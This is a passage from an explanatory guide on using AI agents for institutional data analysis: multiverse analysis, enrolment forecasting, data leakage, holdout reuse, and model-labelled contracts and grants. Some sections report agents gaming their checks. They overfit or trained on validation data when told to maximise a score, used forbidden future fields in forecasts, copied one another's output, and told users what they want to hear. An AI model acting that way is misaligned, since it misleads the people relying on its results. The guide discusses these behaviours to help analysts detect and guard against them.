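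An AI auditor therefore needs the report, the code, the data dictionary and a log of every version tried. It should also run on a different model from the analyst's. A person still has to review the parts that depend on knowing the institution. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 student data projects and found that the two kinds of review detected largely different problems. The AI reviewers were particularly good at finding implementation errors. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by groups of AI agents, the AI reviewers missed problems of interpretation and context.

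### Measuring how unusual a result is

A report can be sound and still unrepresentative, so it helps to know how it compares with other analyses that someone could have done. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value (short for multiverse value). It concerns what would happen if the same data were analysed differently, whereas a p-value concerns what would happen if the same analysis were applied to different data.

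To calculate it, the analyst needs a collection of defensible analyses of the same question. The m-value is then

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it).

Suppose the college has 200 defensible analyses of History's intake, and three of them show a fall of at least 33%, the figure in the original memo. That is 1.5% of the analyses, which is doubled to give m = 0.03. The doubling allows for unusually high as well as unusually low results, as in a two-sided p-value. A result in the middle of the collection has an m-value near 1.

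The collection comes from a procedure that Miao and colleagues call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A model writes several researcher roles, with opposing beliefs and with none.
2. Several agents in each role analyse the data, and software logs every specification they try.
3. A separate reviewer discards specifications with major errors.
4. The analyst compares the reported result with all those that remain.

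For the immigration question, this left 4,392 specifications, of which 71% gave a negative estimate. The central 95% of the estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. The choice of analysis therefore added more uncertainty than sampling did, and a reader who saw only one report with its confidence interval would have badly underestimated the total uncertainty.

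Miao and colleagues then compared 897 results from human teams with this collection. If the teams' results had been typical of it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, including 40% of the statistically significant results. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, although human teams may also have had good reasons to choose methods that the agents rarely used.

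An m-value shows whether a result is unusual among the analyses in the collection, not whether it is wrong. Suppose most agents at the college overlooked the separate code for Film. The one agent that combined Film with Media Studies would get the right answer but a very low m-value, while the common, incorrect result would have a high one.

The m-value also depends on which models, roles and prompts produced the collection. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt theirs with another company's agent, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results, but agreement may be lower on other questions. The 100 specifications in one run build on one another, so a collection of thousands is less informative than its size suggests. The whole collection cost about $100, so for a college, paying for one is easier than finding someone to decide which analyses belong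 in it.

### The case for mapping every reasonable result

Language models make it easy to run many analyses and select one, but they can also make that selection easy to expose. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of the defensible choices and reports all the results together. Statisticians have recommended it for years, but few people had the time to do it. Jessica (2026) writes in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that it is now trivial to turn any paper into a multiverse analysis with a coding agent, but she warns that nuance may get lost.

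In their paper on disagreeing analysts, Gao and Xiao tried this on ten published studies. One agent listed the possible choices, and a second removed the invalid ones before anyone had seen a result. A third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked its work. Each study took hours of agent time and tens of dollars. Most combinations kept the direction of the published effect, but in many the effect was no longer statistically significant. The choices most likely to overturn a conclusion were mostly missing from the published text.

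Their larger study of finance papers had similar results. On average, 68% of the specifications for a claim had the published direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. Those figures may be too low, because the agents often had to rebuild the data from newer versions of the original databases and reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Among the claims the agents did reproduce, an average of 64% of specifications supported the claim when one choice was changed, and 47% when three or more were changed.

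A finding can be true even if it does not hold under every specification. Gao and Xiao note that a real effect can lose significance when an option adds noise or changes what the analysis measures. They add that if readers demand perfect robustness, authors may report only the checks that pass. At the college, Accounting's fall of only 14% between 2025 and 2026 is a poor reason to doubt its longer decline.

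Mapping can also show where a more exact question would resolve the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written method from the soccer study and let them fill in whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the remaining choices made little difference. If estimates still vary widely after such a test, the written question needs another detail.

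### Why ten copies are not ten opinions

Cui and Alexander (2026) recommend running any model-based data analysis several times independently and looking at the distribution of the results. If the runs disagree, the conclusion depends on something other than the data. Agreement is weaker evidence that the conclusion is sound, because all the runs can share an error, as with the outdated programme list.

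Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to prefer the same methods. Gao and Xiao found that each of the two types of Claude model among their 150 agents favoured particular measures, and much of the disagreement was between the types. Together, the agents tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had. Ten runs of a single model could therefore agree on a measure that half of the human analysts would reject.

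Different models are not fully independent either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families that amounted to about two independent votes, once the researchers had allowed for shared errors. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of r, then n runs are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.44, nine runs are worth two. Ten runs are also worth about two, and a hundred are worth only 2.2. Beyond a certain point, extra runs add almost nothing, and the college would learn more from one analysis by a colleague who knows the programmes.

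Changing the model is still worthwhile, particularly if someone has reworded the prompt several times. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) examines research that uses models to produce or label data. It reports that prompts and settings adjusted until one model gave the desired result often did not give that result with the next model.

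### Ten runs at the example college

The college's one-page plan already names a main analysis, which compares average intake in 2022 and 2023 with average intake in 2025 and 2026. The ten runs test whether other reasonable choices lead to the same conclusion. None of them may replace the main analysis, even if one gives a more convenient answer.

1. **Write the rule for disagreement.** The analyst adds it to the plan before starting any run.
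2. **Ask a neutral question.** It should fix what to count and leave the method open. It should not mention the budget gap, the first memo or anyone's expectations. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that three models showed almost no sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, when the input was a question. Statements of belief produced more.
3. **Keep the runs apart.** Each run needs a new conversation and its own folder, containing only the data file and the data dictionary. In trials without such separation, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied one another's output. The analyst does five runs on each of two models from different companies.
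4. **Remove invalid runs without looking at their results.** A colleague reads the list of choices and the code, with the percentages hidden. Any run that contradicts the data dictionary goes out, with a note of the reason, and the analyst replaces it.
5. **Report every valid run.** The table in the memo includes the runs that disagree.

The question for all ten runs could read:

> How has the number of new students in each degree programme changed between autumn 2022 and autumn 2026? Choose the method you think most suitable and calculate every figure with code. List the choices you made and any other versions of the analysis you tried. If you cannot answer part of this from the file, say so.

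Suppose that one run treats Media Studies and Film as unrelated programmes. The colleague removes it because the dictionary says that they separated in 2025, and the analyst runs a replacement. The ten valid runs then give these results:

| Comparison | Runs | Accounting | History | Media Studies with Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two years with last two | 4 | −32% | −6% | +2% |
| 2022 with 2026 | 2 | −41% | −17% | +2% |
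| Straight line through all five years | 2 | −41% | −11% | +3% |
| First three years with last two | 1 | −28% | 0% | +1% |
| Four earlier years with 2026 | 1 | −29% | −24% | +2% |

Under the college's rule, the memo may describe the programme as declining if the main analysis and at least eight of the ten runs show a fall of 20% or more, the mark set in the plan, and the fall also passes the test for chance. If the main analysis and at least eight runs show no such fall, the memo may not use the word "declining". In every other case, the analyst has to find the choice that makes the runs disagree and present it to the administrator. The college chose eight by convention, and no study has tested that threshold.

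Accounting reaches the mark in all ten runs, and its fall is too large to be chance. History reaches it in only one run, so it cannot be described as declining in the memo, and Media Studies with Film never comes close. The first memo's 33% fall for History is larger than any fall in the table. It came from comparing 2025 with 2026, a comparison that none of the ten runs used.

That omission shows how little ten runs can cover. If a model picks a method 20% of the time, ten runs have an 89% chance of including it at least once, but the chance falls to 40% for a method that it picks 5% of the time. The analyst should therefore directly calculate any other comparison that a critic is likely to raise and put it in a separate row that does not count towards the eight.

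A harder case is when the college asks which departments have the most teaching work per post. Suppose six runs count the students enrolled in each department's degrees, and four count all the students in its courses. History has few degree students but teaches a writing course that every first-year student must take, so it looks overstaffed in six runs and understaffed in four. A majority vote would be meaningless because the runs measured two different things, and another ten would probably split similarly. The administrator has to decide which measure fits the decision. The number of students in each department's courses is the right measure for allocating teaching posts, since someone has to teach the writing course whatever happens to the History degree. The analyst records that reason in the plan, specifies the measure in the question and repeats the analysis.

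## Forecasting demand without overfitting

A college knows how many students took each department's courses last year, but it needs a forecast to fill its teaching posts for next autumn. Hospitals likewise plan beds from expected admissions, and benefits agencies set their staffing by expected caseload. A language model can produce such a forecast within a minute, often with a chart whose curve closely follows the past data, but that close fit is poor evidence that the forecast will be right.

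### A perfect fit and a bad forecast

Suppose the college's introductory psychology course enrolled 500, 510, 495, 505 and 500 students over five years. The course seems to attract about 500 students a year, with a little chance variation. The plain average gives a forecast of 502 for year six.

The kind of curve that forecast minus 101 new History students, a fourth-degree polynomial, has five adjustable numbers, so it can match any five counts exactly. The average misses one of these five by 8. For year six, however, the curve gives

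5 × 500 − 10 × 505 + 10 × 495 − 5 × 510 + 500 = 350.

The curve gives minus 165 for year seven. If the course runs in groups of 25, a college that trusted the curve would schedule 14 groups instead of 20.

The large multipliers in the formula cause the problem. One more student in year three would raise the curve's forecast by 10 students, but the average by only 0.2. The curve magnifies small random variations in the data. Overfitting gets worse when a method has more adjustable parts but no more data.

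A forecasting method can overfit even when its inputs are ordinary. An agent might forecast enrolment from the unemployment rate, tuition fees, the advertising budget and the number of local school leavers. A regression with these four inputs and a constant has five adjustable numbers, so it will match five years of data exactly, even if the inputs are random. A memo could then truthfully say that the model "explains 100% of the variation in enrolment", but this would be no evidence that it can predict next year's enrolment.

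### A simple baseline

The first defence against overfitting is to compare the forecast with a simple one, such as last year's figure or the average of recent years. If an elaborate method isn't more accurate than this baseline, the college has no reason to use it.

Simple baselines are hard to improve on when a data series is short and noisy. In *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity*, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2026) note that repeating the last figure outperforms richer methods in such conditions, because the richer methods tend to overfit. They studied new enrolments at a public university, with 19 annual counts each for domestic and international students, and tested time-series foundation models, which learn from large collections of number series instead of text. With added information about search interest and the university's circumstances, these models were competitive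 with classical methods, and some were more accurate, depending on the group of students and the information supplied.

LLMs are weaker at forecasting from numbers alone. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 10,000 forecasting problems from 20 data sets. Their baseline repeats the value from the same point in the previous season, such as using last Monday's figure to forecast next Monday's. An error below 1 in the table means the method was more accurate than the baseline.

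| Method | Information supplied | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Four time-series foundation models | Past values | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Past values | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Past values | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Past values and facts about the future | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Past values and facts about the future | 0.78 |
| MoiraiAgent | Past values and facts about the future | 0.50 |

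When forecasting from past values alone, GPT-5.6 Sol was only 5% more accurate than the baseline and Claude Opus 4.8 was 11% less accurate. Both did better than the baseline over short periods and worse over longer ones. The researchers deliberately chose problems that were difficult for the foundation models, so the comparison doesn't favour those models. Newer LLMs may forecast better. The test also used much longer series than a college's five annual counts.

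Both LLMs that Liu and colleagues tested forecast much better when they received facts about the future, such as the direction of the trend or the timing of a sudden rise. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) also found that leading LLMs were the strongest forecasters it tested when they knew the future values of related factors. An LLM could therefore help a college forecast demand once it has decided to open an evening course or raise its fees. But Liu and colleagues took their facts from what actually happened, whereas a college can supply only its expectations, which may be wrong.

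MoiraiAgent, the most accurate method, runs on GPT-5.6 Sol and can also run code and call a foundation model. Its advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol alone was 5% on short forecasts and 23% on long ones. An office can use an LLM more safely by having it write and run a standard forecasting program and report the results in the same table as the baseline.

### Holdouts and testing forward in time

The second defence is a holdout. The analyst removes some of the data, builds the forecast from the rest and compares it with the removed figures. This would show the analyst that the fourth-degree curve forecasts badly, without waiting for the figures from year six.

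Many machine-learning programs choose the holdout at random, which is wrong for a forecast of next year. If the program removes 2024 and keeps 2023 and 2025, it only has to fill a gap between two known years. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) says more generally that the split has to reflect the conditions in which people will use the model. For a forecast, the holdout must come after all the data used to build the model.

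One held-out year can be lucky or unusual, so the third defence is to repeat the test from several starting years:

1. Use only the counts for 2022 and 2023 to forecast 2024, and record the error.
2. Add the true count for 2024, forecast 2025 and record the error.
3. Add 2025, forecast 2026 and record the error.
4. Average the errors for each method, including the baselines.

Susnjak and Ranathunga tested their enrolment forecasts in this way. The next table shows the average error, in number of students, from the same test on two of the example college's programmes.

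| Method | Accounting | History |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's figure | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| Average of all earlier years | 23.7 | 5.3 |
| Straight line | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Curve through every earlier point | 4.3 | 33.0 |

The curve fits the earlier years perfectly every time, but its forecasts for History are off by an average of 33 students in a programme that attracts about 25. Its errors grow from 12 to 27 to 60 students as it gets more data. A straight line works best for Accounting, which has a steady trend, and the plain average works best for History, which has none.

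With only three tests for each programme, an agent that picks the best of many methods separately for all 40 programmes will choose some that did best by chance. It is safer to choose one method for all programmes of a similar kind, or to use the baseline unless another method is clearly better.

Accuracy one year ahead is also weak evidence of accuracy over longer periods. The straight line projects about 58 new Accounting students in 2027, which is plausible, but minus 2 in 2032.

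Forward testing can overstate accuracy when the LLM makes the forecast itself. A model asked today to forecast 2020 from data up to 2019 has already learned about the pandemic from its training text, and it may use that knowledge even if the prompt forbids it. The analyst can test such a forecast fairly only on years after the model's training ended. A standard statistical program has no such knowledge, although an LLM that chooses or adjusts the program could still pass some on.

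### Prediction intervals and ordinary forecast error

The fourth defence is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next count with a stated probability, usually 95%. Unlike a single number such as 502, it shows an administrator how far off the forecast could be. It is wider than a confidence interval for the average because next year's count will have its own chance variation.

For the psychology course, the analyst can combine the two sources of uncertainty with the square-root rule. Next year's count varies by about √502, and an average of five years has its own smaller error:

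√(502 + 502 ÷ 5) ≈ 24.5.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 454 to 550 students, or 18 to 22 groups of 25. The five past counts varied less than this rule predicts, but five years are too few to assume that future counts will do the same. The college could staff 18 groups now and arrange for up to four more.

An office with more years of data can use the errors from its forward tests to set the range. It can also check its intervals across programmes. If the college publishes 95% intervals for 40 programmes, actual demand should fall outside the interval for about two of them each year. If this happens for eight, the intervals are probably too narrow. Longer forecasts need particular care. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites research on six public data sets which found that the intervals of five foundation models became less reliable the further ahead they forecast.

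Virginia's school enrolment projections show how large an ordinary error can be, even with good data and experienced forecasters. The forecasts come from demographers at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center, not from an LLM. They estimate kindergarten numbers from births five years earlier. For later grades, they use the ratio of a class's size to its size one grade lower the year before.

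The University of Virginia's article *UVA experts say Virginia’s population growth is slowing, school enrollments are falling* reports that the Weldon Cooper Center's 2024 projections showed enrolment falling by 0.5%, or about 6,000 students, in autumn 2025. It actually fell by 1.2%, or nearly 15,000. Zach Jackson, who manages the projections, said that the center could not confidently identify the causes of the extra decline. The center's *Virginia School Enrollment Projections* reports that its "last round" projected a fall of 0.8%, or 10,029 students. The 0.5% and 0.8% figures may come from different rounds.

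Virginia has about 1.2 million public school students, so the 2024 projection missed the total by only about 0.7%. Assuming no change would have missed it by 1.2%. But enrolment fell about two and a half times as much as projected, and budgets often depend on that change. An institution should therefore check how accurately a method has forecast changes as well as totals.

Forecast errors can be much larger for a single school than for a state, where many of them cancel out. A kindergarten class of 60 typically varies by about 8 children (13%) through chance alone. An interval based on past errors also assumes that the future will resemble the past. That assumption failed in autumn 2020, when Virginia's schools lost nearly 40,000 students because of the pandemic, which no one could have predicted from earlier enrolment figures.

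### Information from the future

A forecast can pass its holdout test and still fail in use because of data leakage. Leakage happens when the data used to build or test a forecast contain information that nobody would have when making the real forecast.

Suppose the college wants to know in October which of its 1,400 new students are likely to leave within a year, so it can decide where to place its advisers. The analyst gives an agent the records of earlier students, including the date of each student's exit interview, which staff enter only after a student leaves. The agent finds that nearly everyone with a date in that field dropped out. Its forecast is almost perfect, even on the holdout, because those older records have the same field. But in October no new student has had an exit interview, so the agent predicts that nobody will leave.

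*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make this mistake with hospital records. The agents had to predict which patients would die in hospital, using data that included length of stay and later procedures, neither of which is known when a patient arrives. GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each used such fields in all ten runs on simulated patients when the prompt told them only to maximise accuracy. Neither model used them in ten runs when told to predict at admission and use no later information. A Claude Fable 5.1 run avoided the fields with or without that instruction.

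Every forecasting request should state the date of the forecast, which takes only one sentence. This instruction is not a complete safeguard, because no failures in ten runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. Among older models, DeepSeek V3 used forbidden fields in nine of ten runs despite the instruction, and GPT-4o did so in four.

Leakage may not be obvious from accuracy scores either. On real records of about 430,000 admissions, it raised a common score by only 0.07. That score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A second score, which depends more on how many of the patients marked as high-risk died, rose by 0.38. A reviewer who looked only at the first score could easily have missed the leak.

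The names of the fields are also a poor guide. When Bao and colleagues gave "length of stay" the name "severity index", a check that searched for suspicious names found none of the leaks, while a check based on when each value became available found all of them. The college can do the same by adding that information to its data dictionary:

| Field | When the value becomes available | Use in a forecast on 15 October? |
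|---|---|---|
| Secondary-school grades | At application | Yes |
| Attendance in the first four weeks | Early October | Yes |
| Credits earned in the first year | The following June | No |
| Date of exit interview | After the student leaves | No |

If the agent combines several fields into a new one, such as a "risk score", the latest of their dates applies.

Leakage can also occur while a program prepares the data. For example, a script might fill in missing attendance figures with the average for all years, including the holdout, or choose the ten best inputs before setting any data aside. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes model-written scripts that used test data during preparation, and adds a second agent to check each script before it runs. *SemPipes* (2026) found leakage in several agent-written programs, some of which repeated mistakes from public code on Kaggle, a website for prediction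 contests. People make these errors too. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count in which 648 published papers across 30 scientific fields had leakage.

Google Trends scales search interest from 0 to 100 within the downloaded period, so a peak in 2025 can change the values shown for 2019. Susnjak and Ranathunga therefore standardised these figures separately for each forecast, using only the data available for that forecast.

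### How an agent overfits the holdout

An agent can overfit the holdout by using it to choose among many methods, even if the forecasts themselves don't use it. Suppose an agent tries 100 equally good methods on the psychology course and scores each on the latest year. If their errors are independent and typically about 25 students, the best method has a 96% chance of coming within one student of the true count. The following year, it will miss by about 20 students on average, like the others. Real methods tend to make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the chosen method's score will still overstate its accuracy.

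*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent overfitted to a few test cases. The agent had to estimate an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It tried 34 methods and tested each on results from six models. The average error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. A college that tests an annual forecast from six starting years has similarly few test cases.

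The danger of overfitting is much smaller with more data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude-based agents make up to several hundred attempts on each of eight data sets. The agents compared their attempts on validation data, which is used to choose among methods. Most tasks had at least 5,000 validation examples. The agents' scores on a separate holdout stayed close to their validation scores. Overfitting appeared when the researchers gave the agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. The validation score was then more than 10% better than the holdout score in 38 of 102 results. The agents had often trained their models on the validation data.

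Inconsistent scoring can do as much harm as overfitting. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) measured how much agents lost on Kaggle problems by choosing their final entry on validation scores instead of the true test scores. They ranked the entries by the percentage of human contestants the agent beat. An agent working in one long session lost 1.9 percentage points, while choosing the best of many independent runs lost 6.8. The researchers suggest this is because each independent run designed its own validation test, so the scores weren't comparable. In a shorter experiment, giving the runs a shared starting point reduced the loss from 5.4 points to 2.0, although the final entries were no better.

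In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) used separate software to score every attempt on the same data, and kept the answers hidden from the agents. The agents' average rank rose from 71.8% after one day to 76.0% after three. When the agents scored themselves, it stayed at about 56%. The researchers attribute most of the difference to unreliable scores, including those from lucky data splits and program bugs, rather than to true overfitting. A college with forecasts from ten runs should therefore use one script to score them all on the same years, and disregard the accuracy each run reports.

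A forecast can score worse on the held-out year because of overfitting, or because that year may have been harder to predict. To help distinguish the two, *OWE-Bench* (2026) compares the agents' drop in score with that of a fixed reference design. For an enrolment forecast, the baseline can serve as the reference. If the agent's error rises from 4% to 9% in the held-out year while the baseline's rises from 5% to 10%, the year was harder to predict. If the baseline's error stays at 5%, overfitting is more likely.

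### Limiting what the agent learns from the holdout

Each score an agent receives reveals something about the holdout, so one solution is to reveal less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst divides the records into training data, which the agent can see, and a holdout, which only the checking software can see.
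2. The agent submits a forecasting method, and the software measures its accuracy on both sets.
3. If the two results are close, the software returns the training accuracy. The agent learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they differ by more than a set margin, the software returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

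Adding random noise to the margin also keeps its exact value hidden from the agent. Checking a method that predicts well on both sets doesn't count towards the limit, so the agent can run a very large number of checks as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random characteristics and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could truly predict better than 50%. When they used an ordinary holdout first to select characteristics and then to test the result, the measured accuracy was more than 63%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, though its answers could be off by up to four percentage points.

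The mathematical guarantee requires a large holdout and assumes that the records are independent and come from the same population. The experiment used looser settings than the proof covers. A college with records of several thousand students could use the method for a dropout forecast, but the method would be useless for a forecast based on ten annual totals.

Bertran, Roth and Wu tested a simpler version, in which the agent learns only whether each attempt is better than the best so far. On all eight data sets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. With 5,000 holdout records and 50 attempts, at most seven of them improvements, the basic formula guarantees that the measured accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy for the first result and 4.7 for the seventh. With 500 records, the margins are 7.5 and 15 points, which are too wide for most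 decisions.

For annual totals, the practical solution is to use the holdout only once. A colleague keeps the latest year's figures in a file that the agent can't open. The agent compares its methods on earlier years, the analyst chooses one, and the colleague tests that method and the baseline on the latest year. If the method fails, the college uses the baseline, because the analyst would be choosing a second method after seeing the result, with no untouched year left to test it.

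The analyst then adds the latest year to the data, runs the chosen method again and files the forecast for next autumn with its date and prediction interval. The college can compare this forecast with the 15 October census figure, which neither the agent nor the analyst could have seen when the forecast was made. After a few years of these comparisons, the college will know how large its forecast errors usually are and how much spare capacity to plan for.

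## Sorting contracts, grants and comments with a model

Enrolment figures are numbers, but many institutional records are text. An office may hold thousands of contracts, grant descriptions or survey comments that nobody has time to read. It can ask a model to read each one and attach a label, such as "dispensable", "out of scope" or "complaint". A program then counts the labels and puts the counts in a table like any other data. Checking row counts and official totals won't reveal wrong labels, because a mislabelled record still counts as one record.

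In spring 2025, officials in two US federal agencies used labels from language models to help decide which contracts and grants to cancel.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In February 2025, a presidential order gave US federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, had about 76,000 contracts with private companies. ProPublica (2025), a non-profit news organisation, reports that Sahil Lavingia wrote a script to sort them. He was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, and had no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished the first version on his second day, using AI to write some of the code. The script labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning that the VA could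 supposedly do without them.

ProPublica also examined the code and prompts with outside experts. The script made two passes over each contract:

1. It gave an OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words, and asked for the contract number, the total value and other details.
2. It gave the model the opening text again, with a list of criteria, and asked whether the contract was munchable.

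The opening pages of a contract contain little more than summary information. Other OpenAI models could accept more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had a contract for.

In its first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the script had supplied an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes the model had copied an unrelated number from the page. These values total $37.4 billion, so any estimate of savings based on them would have been useless. The correct values were in the USAspending database, so the script didn't need a model for this step. Counting how often each value occurred would have exposed the error, since 1,100 contracts are very unlikely to have exactly the same price.

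The labels from the second pass were wrong mainly because the criteria were vague. The prompt included instructions to spare "direct patient care" and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves, but no explanation of which support services hospitals depend on. The model therefore flagged internet service for VA offices as too remote from patient care. It flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their tasks as easy to bring in-house, although the VA was planning to cut about 80,000 jobs.

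The first pass found none of the requested details for one contract. The model assumed the contract covered administrative services and flagged it, but it was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients safely. An office can avoid this kind of error by adding a "cannot tell" label and having the script send any record with missing details to a person.

ProPublica found that when DOGE staff clarified the prompt based on past errors, every clarification dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, and none with contracts it had flagged wrongly. Lavingia said one block of instructions probably came from a session in which a colleague found the script not aggressive enough. Revisions like these tend to increase the number of flags whether or not the new ones are right.

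The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said contracting experts and senior staff review contracts several times before the agency cancels any. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said VA staff had corrected the wrong values and no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. VA employees described less careful reviews of DOGE's earlier lists. One remembered having only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters.

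The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. At least two dozen of these were on the script's list, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. This overlap doesn't prove that the script caused the cancellations, and the VA has not explained how it made each decision. A handful of bad labels also can't show how common such errors were among the 2,000 flagged contracts. People who know the VA's work would have to judge a random sample to estimate that. In a follow-up, ProPublica reported that two senators had asked the agency's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

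### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In March 2025, two other DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, began reviewing grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research, teaching and museums in subjects such as history and literature. A May 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) describes their method in detail.

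NEH staff had already rated recent grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the administration opposed. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, he submitted 1,162 descriptions. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

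ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the laws of ancient Rome, and the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings. The words "at all" probably contributed to these answers, because almost any humanities project has some connection to a culture or public access.

The labels were also inconsistent. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme for veterans and others in West Texas to discuss war literature. Before relying on any labels, an office can test for this by changing one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a group or a department, and checking whether the label changes.

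Fox copied ChatGPT's answers and reasons into the lists of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written them. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. In early April, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Kornfield's *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* puts their value at over $100 million. The court found that DOGE had cancelled 1,057 of them solely because its process had linked them to DEI. That process combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings, so the model may not have supplied all 1,057 labels.

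Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The Authors Guild (2026), another plaintiff, reports that she ordered the reinstatement of every cancelled grant.

The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the labels. The court rejected this because officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the labels were the government's own. It also found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had seriously reviewed the reasons ChatGPT gave. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with the model. More accurate labels would not have made the cancellations lawful, because the court objected to using DEI as the criterion.

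### Why half of the flagged contracts can be wrong

Even with a clear definition and the full text, a fairly accurate model can produce a very unreliable list. Suppose an agency has 1,000 contracts, of which 100 are dispensable, and a model correctly labels 90% of the dispensable contracts and 90% of the needed ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dispensable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
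| Needed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The model flags 180 contracts as dispensable, but half of them are needed. It wrongly flags 10% of the 900 needed contracts and correctly flags 90% of the 100 dispensable ones, which comes to 90 contracts from each group. A memo could truthfully call the model "90% accurate", because 900 of its 1,000 labels are right, even though half the contracts on the attached list are needed.

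The share of wrong flags rises as the cases being sought get rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 contracts were dispensable, the same model would flag 18 of them along with 98 needed contracts, so 84% of the flags would be wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, so an administrator who receives such a list should ask what share of the flagged cases a person has confirmed.

### How label errors become false trends

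Wrong labels can also create differences between groups. The share of records that a model flags depends on three things:

flagged share = true share × share of true cases caught + (1 − true share) × share of other cases wrongly flagged.

Suppose the example college collects 400 student comments on Nursing courses and 400 on Business courses, and uses a model to label the complaints. In each subject, 40 comments are complaints, and the model correctly labels 36 of them. In Business, it also wrongly labels 5% of the other 360 comments as complaints, which adds 18. Nursing students write about pain, emergencies and dying patients on their hospital placements, and the model mistakes 20% of their other comments for complaints, which adds 72. In total, the model labels 54 Business comments and 108 Nursing comments as complaints.

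A memo would report that Nursing students complain twice as often. The p-value for this difference is far below 0.001, so it would remain significant after correction for 40 programmes. Such tests account for chance variation in the comments but not for wrong labels, so collecting more comments would only make the false difference look more certain.

The same thing can happen over time within one subject. If the college adds the question "What did you find difficult?" to its survey, students will describe more difficulties, and the model may label these answers as complaints. A new version of the model can also change the error rate. The memo would then report a rise in complaints caused by the form or the software. To compare two years, the analyst should label both years' comments again with the same model and prompt, and check by hand whether the error rates are similar.

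If the error rates are the same everywhere, the labels usually understate real differences rather than create false ones. For example, if a model correctly labels 90% of complaints and 90% of other comments, and complaints double from 10% to 20% of all comments, the share it flags as complaints rises by less than half, from 18% to 26%.

### How often wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions

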